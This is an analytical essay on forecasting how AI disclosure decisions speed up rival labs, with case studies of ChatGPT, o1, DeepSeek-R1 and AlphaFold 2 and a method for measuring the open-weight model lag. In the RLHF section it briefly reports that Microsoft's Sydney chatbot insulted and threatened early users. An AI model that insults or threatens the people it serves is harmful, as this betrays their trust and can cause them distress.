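Suppose Lab A is deciding whether to keep a new method secret, and an analyst asks a manager, an engineer and a researcher who know Lab B how many months secrecy would delay Lab B. The manager knows of a similar project there. The engineer also knows of it but thinks it has serious problems. The researcher, who left last year, believes the project has ended.

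| Source | 5% quantile | Median | 95% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 0 months | 2 months | 4 months |
| Engineer | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Researcher | 17 | 21 | 25 |
| Average of the three quantiles | 7 | 10 | 13 |
| Median of the three quantiles | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Pooled distributions | 0.7 | 7 | 23.5 |

Averaging the quantiles gives a tidy interval of 7 to 13 months. But its centre, 10 months, is at the very top of the engineer's range and outside the other two. Pooling averages the probabilities instead. For each number of months *x*, the analyst takes the chance that each person gives to a delay of at most *x*:

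*F*(*x*) = (*F*ₘ(*x*) + *F*ₑ(*x*) + *F*ᵣ(*x*)) ÷ 3

*m*, *e* and *r* stand for the manager, engineer and researcher. If each person's estimate has a bell-shaped distribution, the pooled 90% interval runs from under one month to almost two years. The pooled distribution gives only about a 17% chance of a delay between 7 and 13 months, the range that averaging the quantiles gives as the 90% interval.

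Averaging quantiles sometimes works better than pooling, as Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013) found for professional forecasts of American economic growth and inflation in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* Those forecasters mostly read the same statistics, so some of their disagreement was probably noise, which averaging removes. The three people at Lab B, however, disagree about whether a project still exists. One of them is right about that, and there is no reason for the truth to lie between their estimates.

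Grace and colleagues also averaged the individual distributions. Averaging the researchers' years would not have worked, because a few people gave enormous numbers. In Adamczewski's reanalysis, the mean answer for when all occupations would have a 50% chance of being automatable was about 784,000 years, and the median was 70. Adamczewski preferred the median distribution, though with very low confidence, and found that it was always more concentrated than the mean distribution. In the Lab B example, the median gives the engineer's range, however far away the other two are.

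A large survey can also look more certain than it is. The confidence band that Grace and colleagues drew around their average narrowed when they surveyed more people, but it shows only how precisely they had measured average opinion. They pointed out that the respondents' predictions had not converged. According to Adamczewski, a quarter of the experts put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. An estimate of a speed-up should therefore show the individual ranges beside the combined one.

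### A question that never resolves

Cooke's method works because the analyst can look up the answers to the seed questions. Nobody can look up a counterfactual date, so analysts usually cannot score forecasts of one (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026, *ForecastBench-Sim*). Someone whose estimates of speed-ups are always three times too large can therefore go an entire career without finding out.

One way to make such a question answerable is to have a panel vote on it later. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025, surveys AI specialists, members of the public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on other questions. LEAP asked when more than half of its panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence existed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026),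 the median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it does happen, a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. A panel could vote on a speed-up in the same way, but forecasters would then be scored on predicting the panel's opinion, including any mistakes its members share.

A conditional question can be scored if its condition comes true, but its answer may not show what the condition caused. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of asking whether the economy will be worse if the Democrats win an election. They may win because the economy is already bad, and then the answer is yes even if they do the economy no harm.

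The same thing can happen with releases. Suppose that it is equally likely that Lab B is 4 months or 16 months from matching Lab A, and that nothing Lab A publishes will change this. If Lab B is close, Lab A hurries to publish first and does so 90% of the time. If Lab B is far behind, Lab A publishes only 10% of the time. The expected wait is then:

if A publishes: 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 16 = 5.2 months

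if A does not: 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 16 = 14.8 months

The difference is 9.6 months, although publishing has no effect. To avoid this error, forecasters need to imagine that something unrelated to Lab B's progress, such as a coin toss, settles the decision. Alexander describes another approach, which is to forecast separately for each combination of relevant circumstances, here once with Lab B close and once with Lab B far behind. Asking people to forecast a thousand combinations would be absurd, but AI forecasters can do it cheaply. They now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. About a year earlier, however, the Forecasting Research Institute tested them on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones.

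### Forecasting both branches before the decision

Before deciding whether to publish, a developer can ask for two forecasts of when Lab B will have the capability, one if the developer publishes and one if it does not. Writing both down then prevents hindsight from changing them. After the decision, the analyst scores the forecast for the choice the developer made and discards the other, much as a prediction market refunds conditional bets when the condition fails. Anthropic's forecast of 6 to 18 months for others to match Claude Mythos can be checked this way, but it is only one of the two forecasts needed.

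The forecasters should also give a range for the difference between the two dates, because it can't be worked out from the ranges for each date alone. Suppose someone's 90% interval for when Lab B will have the capability is 8 to 16 months if Lab A publishes and 12 to 24 months if it does not, with medians of 12 and 18. The median speed-up is 6 months. If the uncertainty comes from something that would move both dates together, such as a late delivery of chips, the 90% interval for the speed-up is 4 to 8 months. If the errors in the two dates are independent, it is about −1 to 13 months.

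Only the forecast for the decision the developer actually made can be scored, which is a serious limitation. After publication, a forecaster who said "12 months if they publish, 12 if they don't" gets the same score as one who said "12 and 30", even though they disagree about the effect of publishing. Over many decisions, some developers will publish and others won't, so both kinds of forecast get tested, though for different models and in different circumstances. A forecaster who does well on both kinds deserves more trust, but could still be wrong about a particular pair of forecasts.

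Conditional questions can show where a disagreement lies. In a pilot, METR asked 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters for the chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress by 2029. The median was 20% for the experts and 8% for the superforecasters. When they supposed that AI had surpassed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians became 20.5% and 18%. So the groups seem to have disagreed mainly about whether AI would reach that level, and less about what would follow. An analyst could learn in the same way whether the manager and the researcher disagree about whether Lab B's project exists or about how useful Lab A's method would be to it.

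Eighteen people are too few for much confidence in these medians, and METR warned that some participants' answers differed by several orders of magnitude. On extreme social consequences, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, the experts' median was above 18% for every event and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%, so an average of about 9% would represent neither group.

Unlike a single survey, LEAP questions the same people more than once. In spring 2026 it repeated a question from the previous summer about AI's impact by 2040, and 74% of the participants who answered both times stayed within one point of their first answer on a ten-point scale. It also asks questions that resolve soon. In April and May 2026, the median expert expected that by the end of the year AI would complete, with an 80% success rate, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. METR reported a result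 of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute planned to identify the panellists who did best on such questions and examine their views on other topics. Their views on speed-ups would deserve more weight than those of untested people, but how much more depends on whether judging speed-ups takes the same skill as answering those questions.

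Simulations allow a direct test of counterfactual forecasts, because an analyst can run events both with and without a change. IARPA, an American agency that funds research for the intelligence services, had hundreds of people predict outcomes in complex simulations as part of FOCUS, its programme on counterfactual forecasting. Lee and colleagues used Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations compete. They copied a saved game, gave a civilisation a different government or 500 extra gold, and let the game continue, so forecasts about the altered game could be checked against what happened. Their human trial has so far covered only ordinary forecasts. Ten people answered 24 questions, and their combined answers scored about the same as spreading the probability evenly over the possible ranges. The game's computer players also follow fixed rules, unlike the managers of a rival laboratory.

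Hidden records offer another way to test claims about past events. *Predicting The Past* (2026) recommends that historians predict what missing evidence would show if it became public. A practitioner who thinks Google would have ignored large language models until 2023 could predict that its budgets from early 2020 contain no plan for one. A lawsuit or an archive might reveal those budgets, which could rule out some accounts of the counterfactual date but would not establish the date itself.

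### When a wide interval is enough

Whether an interval is narrow enough depends on the decision. Suppose Lab A would keep its method secret only if this delayed Lab B by at least a certain number of months. If that minimum falls outside everyone's range, even a very wide range is narrow enough to decide. For example, a secret that has almost no downside for Lab A may be worth keeping whether the delay is 2 months or 20.

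If every month of delay is worth the same, only the average matters. In the Lab B example, averaging the quantiles and pooling the distributions both give a mean delay of 10 months, so a developer that considers secrecy worthwhile for a 6-month delay should keep its method secret either way. But suppose the delay is useful only if it gives software companies a full year to repair their programs. The pooled distribution gives a 33% chance of at least 12 months, while the averaged quantiles, treated as a bell curve, give 14%. A developer that needs at least a 25% chance would keep the method secret under pooling and publish it under averaging.

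The developer can also calculate how much it would gain by settling the disagreement. Suppose the drawbacks of secrecy offset the benefit of 6 months of delay, and the delay will be exactly 2, 7 or 21 months, each equally likely. Keeping the secret has an expected gain of 10 − 6 = 4 months of delay. If the developer could first learn who was right, it would publish if the delay were 2 months, as the manager estimates, and keep the secret otherwise. The expected gain would be (0 + 1 + 15) ÷ 3, or about 5.3 months. Finding out whether Lab B's project still exists is therefore worth at most 1.3 months of delay. If the drawbacks of secrecy offset only 1 month of delay, the developer would keep the secret in all three cases, so the answer wouldn't change its decision.

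Sometimes the break-even point lies in the middle of the range and nobody can learn more in time. The estimate then gives little guidance, and the developer has to consider other things, such as whether it can reverse the choice. Because it can publish a method later but can't undo publication, it has a reason to wait if delay would do little harm and it expects to learn something, though a rival may publish in the meantime.

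## ChatGPT and o1, 2022 to 2025: what changes once others know a thing works

OpenAI launched the chatbot ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, on September 12, 2024. Each time, OpenAI disclosed little new about how it had built the system, and rivals released similar systems within months. The two cases are imperfect tests of what others gain merely from learning that something works, because the rivals already had much of what they needed and some of them had probably heard about the work before OpenAI announced it.

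### What rivals did after ChatGPT

OpenAI published no paper on ChatGPT, but said it had used much the same method as for InstructGPT, a model it had described in March 2022. Rivals could therefore have read about the method eight months before ChatGPT came out. In this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people write good replies for a language model to imitate, then rank several of the model's own replies. A second model learns to predict the rankings, and further training pushes the language model towards replies that would rank highly.

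ChatGPT wasn't OpenAI's best model when it was released. Kevin Roose (2023) reported in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, citing sources inside the company, that GPT-4 was nearly ready and due in early 2023, along with some chatbots that would let people try it. In mid-November 2022, executives told staff to release an older chatbot within two weeks, partly because they feared a rival would release one first. Some employees expected little interest, since Meta's BlenderBot had failed a few months before. Two months after its release, ChatGPT had more than 30 million users.

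| Company | Response | Days after ChatGPT | What it already had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Announced Bard on February 6, 2023, and opened it to a waiting list on March 21 | 68 and 111 | LaMDA, a conversational model it had shown in May 2021 |
| Microsoft | Launched a chatbot in its search engine Bing on February 7 | 69 | OpenAI's next model, which OpenAI had shared with it in summer 2022 |
| Anthropic | Released Claude on March 14 | 104 | A first version of Claude from spring 2022 |
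| Baidu | Presented Ernie Bot on March 16 | 106 | Its own Ernie language models, since 2019 |

Google's change of plan is the best documented. It had kept LaMDA from the public because of worries about safety and accuracy, and Search Engine Land adds that executives worried about giving answers without sources and taking traffic away from publishers. Three weeks after ChatGPT appeared, SiliconANGLE (2022) relayed a New York Times report that Google saw a "code red" threat to its search engine and that its chief executive had upended dozens of meetings to deal with it. Google reportedly gave a team 100 days to build a competitor, according to Quartz. The result, Bard, ran on LaMDA, as Fortune (2023) noted. Google already knew how to build a chatbot, but it learned from ChatGPT that people wanted one badly enough to threaten its main business.

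Baidu reacted similarly. Its chief executive, Robin Li, told an internal meeting in December that ChatGPT was an example of a technology in which Baidu could overtake its rivals, according to Fortune's (2023) report on the company's announcement of its plans for Ernie Bot.

OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, about three and a half months after ChatGPT. If it had skipped ChatGPT and chatbots based on GPT-4 had caused the same alarm, Google would have responded roughly that much later than it did. The delay would have been shorter if another company had launched a popular chatbot in the meantime, and longer if OpenAI had charged for access to GPT-4 and few people had tried it.

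Before launching GPT-4, OpenAI tried to predict effects like these by asking forecasters with good track records how its choices might affect "acceleration risk", its term for racing between developers, lower safety standards and earlier arrival of powerful AI. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), they expected acceleration to fall if OpenAI waited another six months or publicised the model less than GPT-3. OpenAI gave no figures, called the approach experimental and went ahead without the extra six months. It also said recent launches had shown that a quiet announcement may achieve little when the public can easily try something new. It didn't name ChatGPT, which it had introduced in a short blog post as a "research preview".

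### Claude, held back in 2022

Anthropic might have started the rush itself if it had released Claude earlier. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), it said it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to deploy Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had shrunk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later put the delay at "roughly six months" in an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*. He said the company had been unsure how safe the model was and whether it wanted to be the one to start a race. In a 2026 podcast interview that NDTV reported, he gave the fear of an arms race as the main reason.

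The length of the delay depends on the starting date. Counting from spring 2022 to March 2023 gives ten to twelve months. Perrigo writes in *Inside Anthropic* that the company finished training Claude in the summer, which gives seven to nine months. Amodei's figure of six months may exclude the time any launch would have needed.

By Amodei's figure, Claude could have come out in September 2022, about two and a half months before ChatGPT. Holding it back would then have delayed the rush by at most that long, because ChatGPT set it off anyway. Counting from a launch straight after training could raise that maximum to about six months. But Anthropic had only about 50 employees and may not have been able to serve enough people to alarm Google.

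News of Anthropic's unreleased model may have reached OpenAI. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in 2023 that rumours of an Anthropic chatbot had spread inside OpenAI before it rushed ChatGPT out. If those rumours influenced the decision to release ChatGPT, they helped start the race that Anthropic was trying to avoid.

### Christiano's few days and his critic's months

Paul Christiano led some of the work on RLHF at OpenAI before leaving in 2021. As ChatGPT took off, other people worried about AI safety began to ask whether that work had done harm by making AI more profitable. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, replied that the effect on the pace of AI was small. In a footnote that he added later, he made what he called a wild guess: his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had accelerated progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period,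 bringing powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. (The two figures agree, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.)

He thought others would have developed RLHF as soon as it mattered commercially. He also thought that training a model to imitate good dialogues would have worked nearly as well, and that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was free, easy to use and far better than the public expected of a language model. People had underestimated these models since GPT-3, and he expected the release of GPT-4 to correct that if nothing else did.

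A commenter on the post disagreed with almost all of this, arguing that RLHF had turned GPT-3 into a product and that no other laboratory focused on capabilities had built the same thing except Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. DeepMind did use RLHF for Sparrow, a chatbot it described in September 2022 but never released. Sparrow is weak evidence of independent discovery, because Geoffrey Irving, who worked on it, had previously led the language-model RLHF team at OpenAI.

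Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, insulted and threatened some of its early users. The critic took this as a sign that the alternatives to RLHF were not good enough to sell, relying on another commenter's guess that Microsoft had trained Sydney without it. A third commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly. Sydney repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not, so it was a poor test of what careful imitation could do.

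Christiano and the critic also estimated the effect of ChatGPT itself. The critic credited it with about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, out of an estimated total of $200 billion to $500 billion a year. Christiano objected to the $10 billion at first, but was happy to accept an increase of 2 to 5% once he saw how broadly the critic defined AI investment. He guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed artificial general intelligence by 1 to 4 weeks. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, believing that the extra money would go towards general AI much more directly than most investment did, with three to five times the effect per dollar, and that there was a small chance of a much larger effect on competition.

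These figures depend heavily on total investment. Another commenter thought the critic's numbers were too high and guessed that the major companies would invest a combined $50 billion or so in 2023. If the total were near that, $10 billion would be a 20% increase, and Christiano's reasoning would give a much longer speed-up.

Christiano also suggested asking how much earlier a release makes investment happen. If ChatGPT raised investment by $10 billion a year, but GPT-4 would have caused the same increase three and a half months later, then the release added only about $2.9 billion in total. The critic's figure makes more sense if ChatGPT led to spending that GPT-4 would not have caused.

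They also disagreed about how much one event can explain. Christiano complained that if people credited GPT-3, ChatGPT, good chips and Google's leadership with effects this large, the total would far exceed the actual variation in investment. A reply defending the critic pointed out that independent effects don't add up that way. A hundred independent factors that each move investment up or down by $10 billion produce a typical variation of √100 × 10 = $100 billion, not $1,000 billion. An effect of $10 billion from the most popular AI product so far is therefore not absurd, though this doesn't show that it happened.

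### Would later progress repay the speed-up?

Christiano's estimates were low partly because he expected early speed-ups to cause slower progress later. He made this argument in July 2023 in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. There he discussed whether ARC Evals, the group that became METR, should publish its findings on language-model agents, systems that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks. Publishing could help developers improve their agents.

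He compared neglected improvements to dry tinder. If few people work on agents now, easy improvements pile up, and developers will rush to make them once funding increases. Making some of them today leaves fewer for later. The same applies to chips. If laboratories buy every available chip this year, they can train larger models next year, but the next increase has to wait until manufacturers make more chips, and the one after that until they build new factories.

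If a fraction *r* of the initial gain comes back as slower progress later, then:

lasting speed-up = initial speed-up × (1 − *r*)

Christiano's best guess for work on agents was *r* = 0.5, meaning that half of a one-day speedup in AI now would be lost later. He was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9. The average *r* for AI progress as a whole has to be zero, because moving everything forward by one day makes it all happen one day earlier. He thought that software improvements would generally have a positive *r*, while more or better chips would have an *r* well below zero, meaning that an early gain grows.

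He also thought that time is worth more when AI is more capable, because researchers can then study dangerous behaviour directly and governments pay more attention. If a later day is worth *v* of today's days, the change in useful preparation time for each day of acceleration is:

*r* × *v* − 1

With *r* = 0.5 and *v* = 2, roughly Christiano's guesses, the result is zero, so acceleration neither helps nor harms. With no repayment, the world loses a full day. With *r* = 0.9, it gains the equivalent of 0.8 days. His range for *r* is wide enough to change whether acceleration helps or harms. He still favoured publishing, because he guessed that the benefit of better understanding what AI can do was 5 to 10 times the harm from acceleration. He argued that people who build language models already have a good sense of the models' abilities, so published tests mostly inform everyone else.

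Some people expect early progress to lead to still more progress, which is the opposite of repayment. Christiano said he had heard this view but hadn't seen anybody lay it out. His critic's worry about competition is a partial case for it. ChatGPT drew Google and Microsoft into a race, and large companies that enter a field do not leave once they have made the easy improvements. They hire and train more researchers, and the critic thought they would also make AI harder to regulate. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, likewise called the competition a "race to the bottom".

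In his interview, Amodei described a mechanism that favours momentum. He said the cost of a given level of AI fell about fourfold a year, but developers' spending on models rose about tenfold a year because cheaper intelligence made it worth paying for more. If early progress attracts money like this, it may add more to later effort than it uses up. His figures don't establish this, though, because spending might have grown just as fast without any particular release.

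The dispute means that any estimate of a speed-up depends on which later development is measured. Cottier's estimate of a six-month speed-up from GPT-3 applies to the next large models at DeepMind and Google. With Christiano's *r* of 0.5, GPT-3 would have moved much later models forward by only three months. With momentum, it would have moved them forward by more than six.

### What OpenAI showed and hid with o1

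Christiano doubted that single innovations mattered much. One of his examples was chain of thought, in which a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers. He said several people had found this independently within two months of GPT-3's release, and that OpenAI's staff had discussed it before training GPT-3. OpenAI later trained o1 to do it well.

The announcement consisted mostly of results. On the 2024 problems from the AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% on average. The new model solved 74% with one attempt at each. OpenAI also published two charts showing that the score rose, one with more computing used to train the model to reason and the other with more time spent reasoning before answering. The charts may have been more useful than the score to a rival deciding how to use its computing budget.

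OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning, citing competitive advantage among other reasons, though it published a few complete examples. It withheld the training algorithm, the practice problems and the way it scored the model's attempts. But it did say that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward, and this gave competitors a rough idea of which methods to pursue.

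| Model | Developer | Announced | Days after o1 | What the developer shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | November 20, 2024 | 69 | Hosted access, with the reasoning visible |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | November 28 | 77 | Weights |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | December 19 | 98 | Hosted access, with the reasoning visible |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 20, 2025 | 130 | Weights and method |
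| Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot | January 20 | 130 | Method |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 17 | 158 | Hosted access |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 24 | 165 | Hosted access, with the reasoning visible |

These are announcement dates, which can fall long after developers first had the capability. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports hearsay that Anthropic reproduced this kind of model within about two weeks of o1's announcement. If so, the 165 days in the table overstate the time Anthropic took after the announcement by about five months. Its lag behind OpenAI would still be longer than two weeks, because OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it.

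Epoch AI uses the rush to follow o1 as an example of a possible "four-minute mile" effect, in which one success convinces others that something can be done, so they put a lot of effort into doing it too. The name comes from Roger Bannister, who in May 1954 became the first person to run a mile in under four minutes. John Landy ran an even faster mile 46 days later. But Landy had been within about two seconds of four minutes since 1952, so it's hard to say how much Bannister's success influenced him. The influence of o1 on the laboratories that followed it is similarly uncertain.

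### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek's paper on R1 gave a detailed account of one way to make a reasoning model. It started from DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary language model that the company had released in December 2024, and gave it problems with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics with a definite result and code that has to pass tests. For each problem the model wrote a group of attempts. Each attempt earned one reward if the final answer was right and another, with the same weight, for putting the reasoning in the required format. Training then made attempts more likely or less likely according to how they compared with the rest of the group:

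*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Here *rᵢ* is the reward for attempt *i*, and *Aᵢ* sets how strongly training encourages that attempt. Leaving the format reward aside, suppose the model makes four attempts and only one is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, which makes *Aᵢ* +1.73 for the correct attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. Scoring attempts against their group's average takes less computing than the usual approach, which needs a second large model to estimate how well each attempt ought to do. DeepSeek calls the method group relative policy optimization, or GRPO.

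DeepSeek first trained a model using GRPO with no worked examples, and called it R1-Zero. During training, its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, close to o1's. The model learned by itself to write longer reasoning and to go back over its mistakes. But its reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages.

To make R1, DeepSeek therefore began with a few thousand readable examples of long reasoning and then repeated the reinforcement learning. It had that model write many more solutions, kept the good ones, and added examples of ordinary tasks, for a total of about 800,000. After training V3 on these, it did a last round of reinforcement learning that also covered general helpfulness and safety. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, about the same as the finished version of o1 that OpenAI had released in December. The paper also reported that scoring each step of the reasoning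 and searching through a tree of possible steps hadn't worked well for DeepSeek. Many outsiders had guessed that o1 relied on one or both of these methods.

### Did o1's announcement cause R1?

DeepSeek could have started its reasoning model after o1 was announced. Reasoning training starts from a finished language model, so it takes much less time than building GPT-3 did. DeepSeek's 69 days would have been plenty if Anthropic really needed only two weeks. A similar interval would have been too short for anyone to copy GPT-3 if they began only after reading the paper.

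DeepSeek had already been working in this direction, though. It published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before o1, in a paper on a small mathematics model. Reinforcement learning raised that model's score on a standard set of competition problems from 46.8% to 51.7%, a useful gain but much smaller than R1-Zero's. The company used GRPO again that June for a programming model. So it already had the algorithm, but it may have lacked a reason to believe that far more of the same training would produce a far larger gain until OpenAI's charts showed this.

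Rumours could also have encouraged a competitor. Reuters reported in November 2023 that OpenAI had a project called Q* which could solve school mathematics problems, and in July 2024 that the company was working on advanced reasoning under the name Strawberry. An attentive competitor had heard hints of the capability up to ten months before o1's announcement. Delaying the announcement would not have removed those hints, but a rumour is a much weaker reason than a published chart to commit thousands of chips.

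OpenAI suspected a more direct connection and accused DeepSeek of tricking the hosted o1 model into revealing its hidden reasoning, according to *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects. OpenAI did not publish evidence that would let outsiders check this. Stolen reasoning would have been most useful for the few thousand readable examples at the start of R1's training. It would explain much less about R1-Zero, which had no such examples. As the Interconnects article points out, a model has to generate its own attempts during reinforcement learning, and another model's answers can't replace them. DeepSeek later acknowledged that the web pages in V3's training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned something from them indirectly.

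In contrast to the accusation, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, wrote in January 2025 that DeepSeek had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1. His statement is fairly strong evidence, since he knew OpenAI's method and his company gained nothing from his saying so.

The need for V3 also limited how much time o1 could have saved DeepSeek. R1 was built on V3, which DeepSeek released only 25 days before R1. Knowing about o1 could have led DeepSeek to start the reasoning training sooner or spend more on it, but probably did little to speed up V3. If DeepSeek would have tried large-scale reinforcement learning on V3 anyway, o1 may have saved it a few weeks. If it would have spent the first half of 2025 on something else, o1 could have saved it six months or more. A speed-up of several years is hard to believe, because DeepSeek already had GRPO and Moonshot arrived at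 a similar method at the same time. DeepSeek's internal plans from the summer of 2024 would narrow the range, but the company has not published them.

### AlphaFold 2, copied from an outline

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, allows a closer look at how much the missing details mattered. In November 2020 it won the CASP14 prediction contest by a wide margin, but DeepMind described the approach only in outline. Competitors knew that the system went directly from sets of related protein sequences to a final structure, used attention (the mechanism language models use to relate distant words), and handled rotations in space consistently in its last part. They did not know its exact design, which errors its training penalised, or the rest of the training procedure.

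A team at the University of Washington used this outline to build RoseTTAFold and posted a first paper within seven months, in June 2021. Epoch AI estimated from a published chart that RoseTTAFold scored about 80 and AlphaFold 2 about 90 on the contest's proteins, on a 100-point measure of how well the predicted shape matches the real one. Both teams published full papers on July 15, 2021, and DeepMind also released its code. In 2022, academics who had DeepMind's paper retrained AlphaFold 2 from scratch, in a project called OpenFold, and matched the original's accuracy.

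Other differences make it hard to credit 80 points to the news and the outline and another 10 to the details. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half as much computing, so a shorter training run may explain some of the 10 points. The Washington team had also come second in the same contest and had been predicting protein shapes for two decades, so it would have improved its method in 2021 whatever DeepMind had done. Less experienced biologists had to wait for someone to give them a program to run.

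None of these cases isolates the effect of merely knowing that something is possible. The Washington team also knew the outline of AlphaFold 2, everyone knew that o1 used reinforcement learning, and Google already had its own chatbot in 2022. Even so, the cases suggest that hiding the details does little to delay a laboratory that has its own version of the main ingredients. The expensive decision for such a laboratory is which of many plausible projects should get most of its chips and staff, and a convincing result shows it which one to choose. A developer that wants to slow its strongest rivals would therefore have to hide the result as well, and keep it from leaking. Hiding the method and the weights still does a lot to slow everyone else.

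### What R1's own publication changed

DeepSeek then published R1's method and weights. Within days, a group at the University of California, Berkeley reported that it had reproduced R1-Zero's behaviour on a simple number game for about $30. Hugging Face began an open project to reconstruct the training code and data, which DeepSeek had not released. People who couldn't afford reinforcement learning could use R1's weights or train small models on its answers.

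It's harder to say how much sooner this happened because of DeepSeek. Moonshot published its Kimi k1.5 paper on the same day as R1, and it too reported that fairly simple reinforcement learning was enough, without step-by-step scoring or tree search. As with the two simultaneous proofs of Parisi's conjecture, withholding either paper alone would have delayed the main lesson very little. But Moonshot didn't release its weights, and Alibaba's QwQ, which was already available to download, was a weaker preview version. For people who needed a strong reasoning model on their own machines, DeepSeek's decision to release the weights probably saved more time than its decision to publish the method.

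The leading American laboratories had less to gain. OpenAI had announced o3, the successor to o1, a month before R1 appeared, and Google had released a reasoning model by then. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet 35 days after R1, but if the hearsay about Anthropic's two weeks is true, the company had known how to build such a model since the previous autumn, so the release may not have been a reaction to R1.

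R1 also changed what other developers chose to disclose. Baidu had been committed to closed models, but in 2025 it released the weights of Ernie 4.5 and, according to Epoch AI, cited DeepSeek as a reason. Google, by contrast, hid the full reasoning of its Gemini models, which users had been able to read, probably because it feared that competitors would train on it. Some well-known early research on reasoning had already used that text as training data.

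## The gap between closed and open models, 2024 to 2026, and what explains it

DeepSeek released R1's weights about four months after OpenAI announced o1. Analysts now routinely measure intervals like this to find how far the best open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, which people can use only as a hosted service. They take an open model's test score, find when a closed model first scored as high, and count the time between the two results.

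### How to read a lag off a list of scores

No single test works for this over several years. Early models get almost everything wrong on a hard one, and later models get almost everything right. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains the statistics. Each model has one ability level, *a*. Each benchmark has a difficulty, *d*, which is the ability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope, *s*, which sets how sharply scores rise with ability. In the usual form of such a model:

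expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*s* × (*a* − *d*)))

If *d* is 150 and *s* is 0.2, a model with an ability of 145 should score about 27%, and one at 155 about 73%. A computer finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores at once, so two models get comparable ability estimates even if their benchmarks only partly overlap.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on July 16, 2026, has an ECI of 157.3. These closed models set the records in the months before it:

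| Closed model | Released in 2026 | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 5 | 156.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 5 | 158.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 23 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 9 | 162.5 |

The first closed model to beat Kimi K3's score was GPT-5.4 Pro, which came out 133 days before K3, so the lag is 4.4 months. The lag is 5.3 months if counted from GPT-5.3 Codex, which K3 slightly outscored. But the 90% interval for K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7, so K3 may actually be as good as GPT-5.4 Pro.

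A rule that Epoch AI used in May 2026 allows for this uncertainty. It counts from the last day on which the best closed model was not significantly better than the open one. By that rule, K3 was level with the leaders' models up to April 23, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, so it was only 2.8 months behind. (This assumes that GPT-5.5 Pro's lead over K3 is statistically significant, which looks likely but close.)

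Epoch AI applied the rule to every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, and found an average lag of four months. When it required the open model to have the higher score outright, the average rose to six months. A rough check supports the longer figure. Open models were 8 points behind on average, and the record has been rising by about 14 points a year, so the gap is 12 × 8 ÷ 14, or almost seven months of progress.

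A lag also grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the Progress Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4. On December 3 it was still the best open model, but it was 93 days behind. An average over all days includes this waiting time, but the lag on release day does not.

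### The estimates side by side

Two government bodies have made their own comparisons. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers hacking ability. AISI's American counterpart, CAISI, tested GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026 by the Chinese developer Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later estimate for hacking, based on Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. Another comparison, from spring 2026, separated private benchmarks, whose questions are secret, from public ones.

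| Estimate | Date | Tests | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
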